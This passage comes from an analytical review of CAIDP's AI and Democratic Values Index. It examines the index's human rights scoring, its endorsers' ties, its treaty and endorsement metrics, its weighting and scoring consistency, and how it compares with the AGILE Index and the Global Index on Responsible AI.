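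CAIDP also has a stake in the answer. In May 2025 it urged state attorneys general to oppose any federal law that would override state AI rules, and in July 2026 it went to court to support a California law on training data transparency. This advocacy is a good reason for CAIDP to publish how many points state laws contributed, though not a reason to ignore those laws.

### A democratic decline that leaves the score unchanged

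The human rights mark almost certainly did not contribute to the downgrade. CAIDP bases this mark on Freedom House's label. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100, down from 84 a year earlier, but still rates it Free, so both scores earn a full point under CAIDP's rule. Dawn's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index* (2026) reported that the score was the country's lowest since Freedom House began its assessments.

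The label would change only after a much larger fall. Freedom House sorts a country's scores for political rights and civil liberties into bands, which together determine the label. The United States has 32 points out of 40 for political rights and 49 out of 60 for civil liberties. It would need to lose at least nine more points to become Partly Free, for example three on political rights and six on civil liberties. At the pace of the past year, that would take three years.

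V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, found a far steeper decline. Its liberal democracy score for the United States fell by 24% in 2025, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* (2026). This was the fastest fall V-Dem had recorded for an established democracy.

Both organisations rely on expert judgment (Pew Research Center, 2026), so V-Dem's score is not purely objective. V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Good God and colleagues, 2026). The two organisations also measure somewhat different things. V-Dem's liberal democracy score depends heavily on how well courts and the legislature restrain the executive, and much of the change in the United States was in those restraints.

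CAIDP could replace the three-value mark with a proportional one, but the total would change little. With Freedom House's scores, the US mark would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.81. V-Dem's scale runs from 0 to 1, so a 24% fall could lower the mark by at most 0.24 points. Both drops are smaller than half a point, the smallest change the index now allows. The choice between Freedom House and V-Dem would matter more than the switch to a finer scale, and the equal weighting of the twelve metrics would limit the effect of either.

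A scale with enough labels can show a change like this one. Civicus, an international group that monitors civic freedoms, moved the United States from "narrowed" to "obstructed", according to Truthout's *Report Downgrades US Civic Rating to Obstructed Due to Trump's Actions*. If CAIDP spaced Civicus's five labels evenly between one point and zero, the United States would have lost a quarter of a point.

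## How the index was received and how far its scores can be relied on

Independent assessments of the April 2024 and April 2025 editions are scarce. CAIDP's staff, partners and contributors appear to have written most of the published commentary. No government seems to have publicly disputed its rating, and nobody outside CAIDP seems to have rescored a sample of countries. Readers can therefore judge the scores' reliability mostly from the method and from how the results compare with other rankings.

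### Press, governments and scholars

Yoder and Randolph wrote what is probably the most detailed press article on the April 2025 edition, for Tech Policy Press, and disclosed in it that they were the edition's editor and CAIDP's associate director. The outlet's editor, Justin Hendrix, later spoke on the panel about the 2026 edition at its launch, according to the programme, CAIDP's *Ai and Democratic Values Roundtable* (2026). A short notice by Spanz (2025), *The bible of AI and democracy is here*, mostly repeats CAIDP's press release and gets the month of publication wrong. In the clearest example of independent reporting, which is about the 2026 edition, Whitford called the index "prominent" and looked for an explanation of the US result.

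The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) lists examples of international AI measures from the OECD, Oxford Insights, Stanford and Tortoise Media, but does not include CAIDP's index among them.

Korea's science ministry is the best example of a government advertising its rating. In February 2022 it announced Korea's rise to the top tier, as Kim reported, and the minister promised to keep promoting ethical AI. There seems to have been no similar announcement about the 2024 or 2025 edition. In July 2024 the Dutch government advertised its first place in a different ranking (Digital Government, *Netherlands Takes First Place in the Global Index on Responsible AI*, 2024).

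Some people have used the index as a reference work and ignored the rankings. Utah's state legislature has a copy of the April 2023 edition among its papers, presumably as background on AI policy elsewhere. Snell, Mohamed and colleagues cite the index as related work in *AI-amplified democratic backsliding* but don't use its scores in their own pilot index of 27 countries. Some endorsements are also mainly about the country reports. Justin Longo of the University of Regina called the reports "an extremely valuable collection of case studies" and did not mention the ranking.

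It seems right to rely more on the country reports than on the ranking. The 2025 volume has more than 7,000 footnotes for 80 countries, or nearly 90 per country if they were all in the country reports, so a reader can check much of what the reports say. The ranking also depends on the choice of twelve questions and a judgment about what counts as "partly", which are much harder to check. CAIDP's summaries need some care too. For example, Rotenberg's 2026 slides date the African Union's AI strategy to 2025, a year late.

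### The endorsements

The Center for AI and Digital Policy published six endorsements with the April 2025 edition. Rotenberg's 2026 lecture added one from Alain Berset, who heads the Council of Europe. Four of the seven endorsers have a known connection with CAIDP:

| Endorser | Affiliation | Connection with CAIDP |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriela Ramos | UNESCO, at the time | Called UNESCO a partner of CAIDP; later honorary chair of ShadowC20, a group launched at CAIDP's April 2026 event |
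| Alain Berset | Council of Europe | Received a CAIDP award at the same event |
| Wonki Min | Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology | Member of the 2020 research team |
| Armando Guio Español | Berkman Klein Center, Harvard | Spoke on the launch panel for the April 2024 edition |
| Edward Santow | University of Technology Sydney | None mentioned |
| Kutoma Wakunuma | De Montfort University | None mentioned |
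| Justin Longo | University of Regina | None mentioned |

These ties are not a sign of bad faith, because AI policy is a small field and the people who know the index well have often worked with the people who make it. Some endorsers have disclosed their ties. When World Privacy Forum commended the second edition, it said that its director, Pam Dixon, had contributed to the first two.

Ramos and Berset also had an institutional interest in the index, because each held a senior post in an organisation whose agreement counts towards a country's score. The index therefore gives governments a reason to apply UNESCO's Recommendation or sign the Council of Europe's treaty. Their praise is good evidence that the index is useful to international bodies, but much weaker evidence that its scores are accurate. None of the seven endorsers mentions having checked a score.

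CAIDP has also been a little careless with the endorsements. Ramos wrote hers for the April 2024 edition, and CAIDP reused it a year later. In an earlier version of CAIDP's announcement, Longo praised the "AIDV Index". The quotation now says "CAIDP Index Index", probably because someone replaced the old name automatically. The meaning hasn't changed, but CAIDP should have kept Longo's words.

### Campaigning for the treaty and scoring it

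In one of the few published criticisms of the index, reviewers asked for a more detailed treatment of human rights. CAIDP acknowledged their comments in the April 2023 edition, but the Freedom House rule it introduced in that edition did not provide this detail.

No published critic seems to have raised the objection about the treaty, which follows from the index's method. CAIDP campaigns globally for the AI treaty and has publicly urged governments to sign and ratify it. Support for the treaty is also the first of seven policy recommendations in the April 2025 edition. By 2026, CAIDP was scoring countries on whether they had endorsed the treaty, so a government could improve its rating by doing what CAIDP asked.

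CAIDP can reasonably reply that whether a country has signed is a matter of public record, so enthusiasm for the treaty can't distort the mark. The treaty is also directly about AI, human rights and democracy, so it would be odd to leave it out. And CAIDP doesn't turn every campaign into a metric. It supported the EU AI Act and wants a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights, but no metric covers either.

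This reply addresses the worry about biased marking, but CAIDP still chose the metric. A government that has not signed the treaty loses the point even if its own laws protect the same rights. CAIDP could fix most of the problem by publishing each country's total with and without the treaty metric.

CAIDP also advises governments it rates. In 2024 and 2025 it sent comments to the British and Dutch data protection authorities and to India's technology ministry. This is normal for an advocacy group, and it probably helps the researchers understand those countries. But CAIDP scores countries on public participation, and it may find it hard to judge neutrally how meaningful a consultation was if it took part in it.

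### Points for signing

Four of the twelve metrics in Rotenberg's 2026 list are for endorsing the OECD Principles, the Universal Declaration, the AI treaty and guidance on AI privacy, so a country can earn a third of the available points through formal endorsement. This objection also follows from the method, but research for another ranking, the Global Index on Responsible AI, gives it some support.

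The first edition of that ranking, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), covered 19 policy areas. Scores were highest for international cooperation, and most countries that did well in that area cited their adoption of the UNESCO Recommendation, which all 193 UNESCO member states had adopted. The second edition looked at whether countries put their policies into practice. The Global Center on AI Governance, the South African think tank behind the ranking, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* that there was evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a country had a policy framework in force.

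CAIDP can reply that it has separated endorsement from implementation since the first edition, so anyone with the twelve marks can leave the endorsements out. Doing this raises Japan's 2020 score only slightly, from 71% of all the points to 75% of the implementation points (4.5 out of 6). The result could be different for other countries.

CAIDP gave four countries top marks for helping to create the OECD Principles. These are harder to defend as marks for implementation. The best defence is that creating the Principles took years of work. According to Herald Business, Japan brought AI governance to the G7 in 2016, and the discussion eventually led to the Principles.

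### Equal weights and coarse marks

Researchers have made a similar objection to other indices. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) examines whether the choice of weights affects countries' positions in the Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries by a weighted sum. It also cites a recommendation that index makers test how much their results depend on the weights.

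Snell and colleagues ran tests of this kind on their own index. The ranking changed little under almost every alternative, but New Zealand fell from 10th to 19th of 27 countries when they replaced the ordinary average with a geometric mean. With an ordinary average, a high score in one area makes up for a low score in another. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together and then takes a root, so a low score lowers the result more.

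CAIDP's plain sum ranks countries exactly as an ordinary average would, so a signature can offset a lack of oversight. CAIDP could not simply switch to a geometric mean, though:

geometric mean = (mark 1 × mark 2 × … × mark 12)^(1/12)

A "no" is worth zero, so a single one would reduce the whole score to zero, however good the other eleven marks were. CAIDP would have to change both the marks and the formula, or set a minimum for the most important metrics.

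The simple method has advantages. Anyone can redo the sum, and CAIDP can't adjust the weights to help a country it likes. A "partly" for oversight can cover both a nearly independent regulator and a very weak one, but a ten-point scale would require finer judgments and give researchers many more ways to disagree.

### Whether the researchers judge alike

The method also leaves room for inconsistent scoring. With so many contributors, many of them still in training, one team could easily answer "partly" where another would answer "yes". CAIDP's safeguards against this look weaker than those of some other organisations. V-Dem, for example, typically has five or more experts rate each indicator so that no single opinion has too much influence.

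Rotenberg replies that CAIDP scores each metric from primary sources, legal texts and official actions. This works well for the four endorsement metrics, and the human rights score comes from Freedom House, so two careful researchers should agree on all five. The other seven metrics leave more room for judgment, especially those on participation and oversight.

CAIDP also reviews old scores every year and invites readers to send corrections, so mistakes can be fixed. But a country's score can also change with each review because new researchers interpret the same policy differently. CAIDP could measure this by having two teams score the same countries separately and publishing how often they agreed.

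### Why China can rank second and still be in Tier IV

The AGILE Index, a ranking of AI governance with authors from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives very different results from CAIDP's index. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ranked the United States first and China second among 14 countries. The next edition covered 40 countries and ranked China first and the United States second. CAIDP's April 2026 edition places the United States in Tier III and China in Tier IV.

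Much of the difference comes from what the two groups measure. Unlike CAIDP, AGILE includes a country's level of AI development, where the United States and China are far ahead of most others.

AGILE also covers the laws and other instruments a government uses to govern AI, and China has many. CAIDP listed China's "legislative package on AI" among the highlights of 2023, and Rotenberg included a Chinese regulation among the major new laws of 2025. But he described it as being about state control, content moderation and limited algorithmic transparency. A law like that adds to the amount of AI governance in a country, but CAIDP is looking for something closer to a way for people to challenge the government, which the law may not provide. China also doesn't get the human rights point, because Freedom House rates it Not Free.

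AGILE's first edition ranked the United States first, which is a reason not to dismiss it as a Chinese project that favours China. A separate index released at a conference in China in July 2026 also ranked the United States first, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI is a closer comparison because it also examines human rights and draws on the UNESCO Recommendation and the OECD Principles. The Global Center on AI Governance released the second edition on 8 July, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. The center hired a local expert in each of 135 countries and scored each country out of 100. The average score was about 35.

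| Country | CAIDP tier, April 2026 | Global Index on Responsible AI, second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | I | 74.66 |
| France | II | 70.32 |
| Netherlands | I | 69.58 |
| Japan | I | 55.66 |
| Canada | I | 55.17 |
| United States | III | 53.34 |
| Korea | II | 47.69 |
| China | IV | 43.58 |

The two rankings are fairly similar at the top. Norway came first in the Global Index, the Netherlands fifth and the United Kingdom seventh, and all three are in CAIDP's Tier I. China is the lowest of the eight countries in both. But Canada and the United States are less than two points apart in the Global Index and two tiers apart in CAIDP's index. The United States ranks above Korea in one index and below it in the other.

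Canada and the United States have both signed the treaty, so it can't explain the gap between them. Timing may explain some of it. The Global Index covers November 2023 to September 2025, and President Biden's order on AI was in force for more than half of that period. The April 2026 edition of CAIDP's index covers 2025, when the order was in force for less than three weeks. The Global Index gives credit for the work of civil society, which may raise the United States' score, since many groups there work on AI policy. It also covers subjects, such as workers' rights and children's rights, that have no separate metric in CAIDP's index.

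The United States has slipped in both rankings. It was fifth in the first edition of the Global Index, according to the Global Center on AI Governance (2024), and outside the top fifteen in the second. Changes in method between editions could explain some of that fall, but the fall is still the best outside support for CAIDP's downgrade.

The Global Index is not a fully independent check on CAIDP's scores. Adams and colleagues adjusted the first edition's scores with data from the World Bank and Freedom House, and CAIDP also uses Freedom House, so errors in Freedom House's data could affect both rankings. The Global Index also has ties to outside interests. The Global Center on AI Governance describes it as a research and advocacy initiative, and the Canadian and British governments, which it rates, helped fund it.
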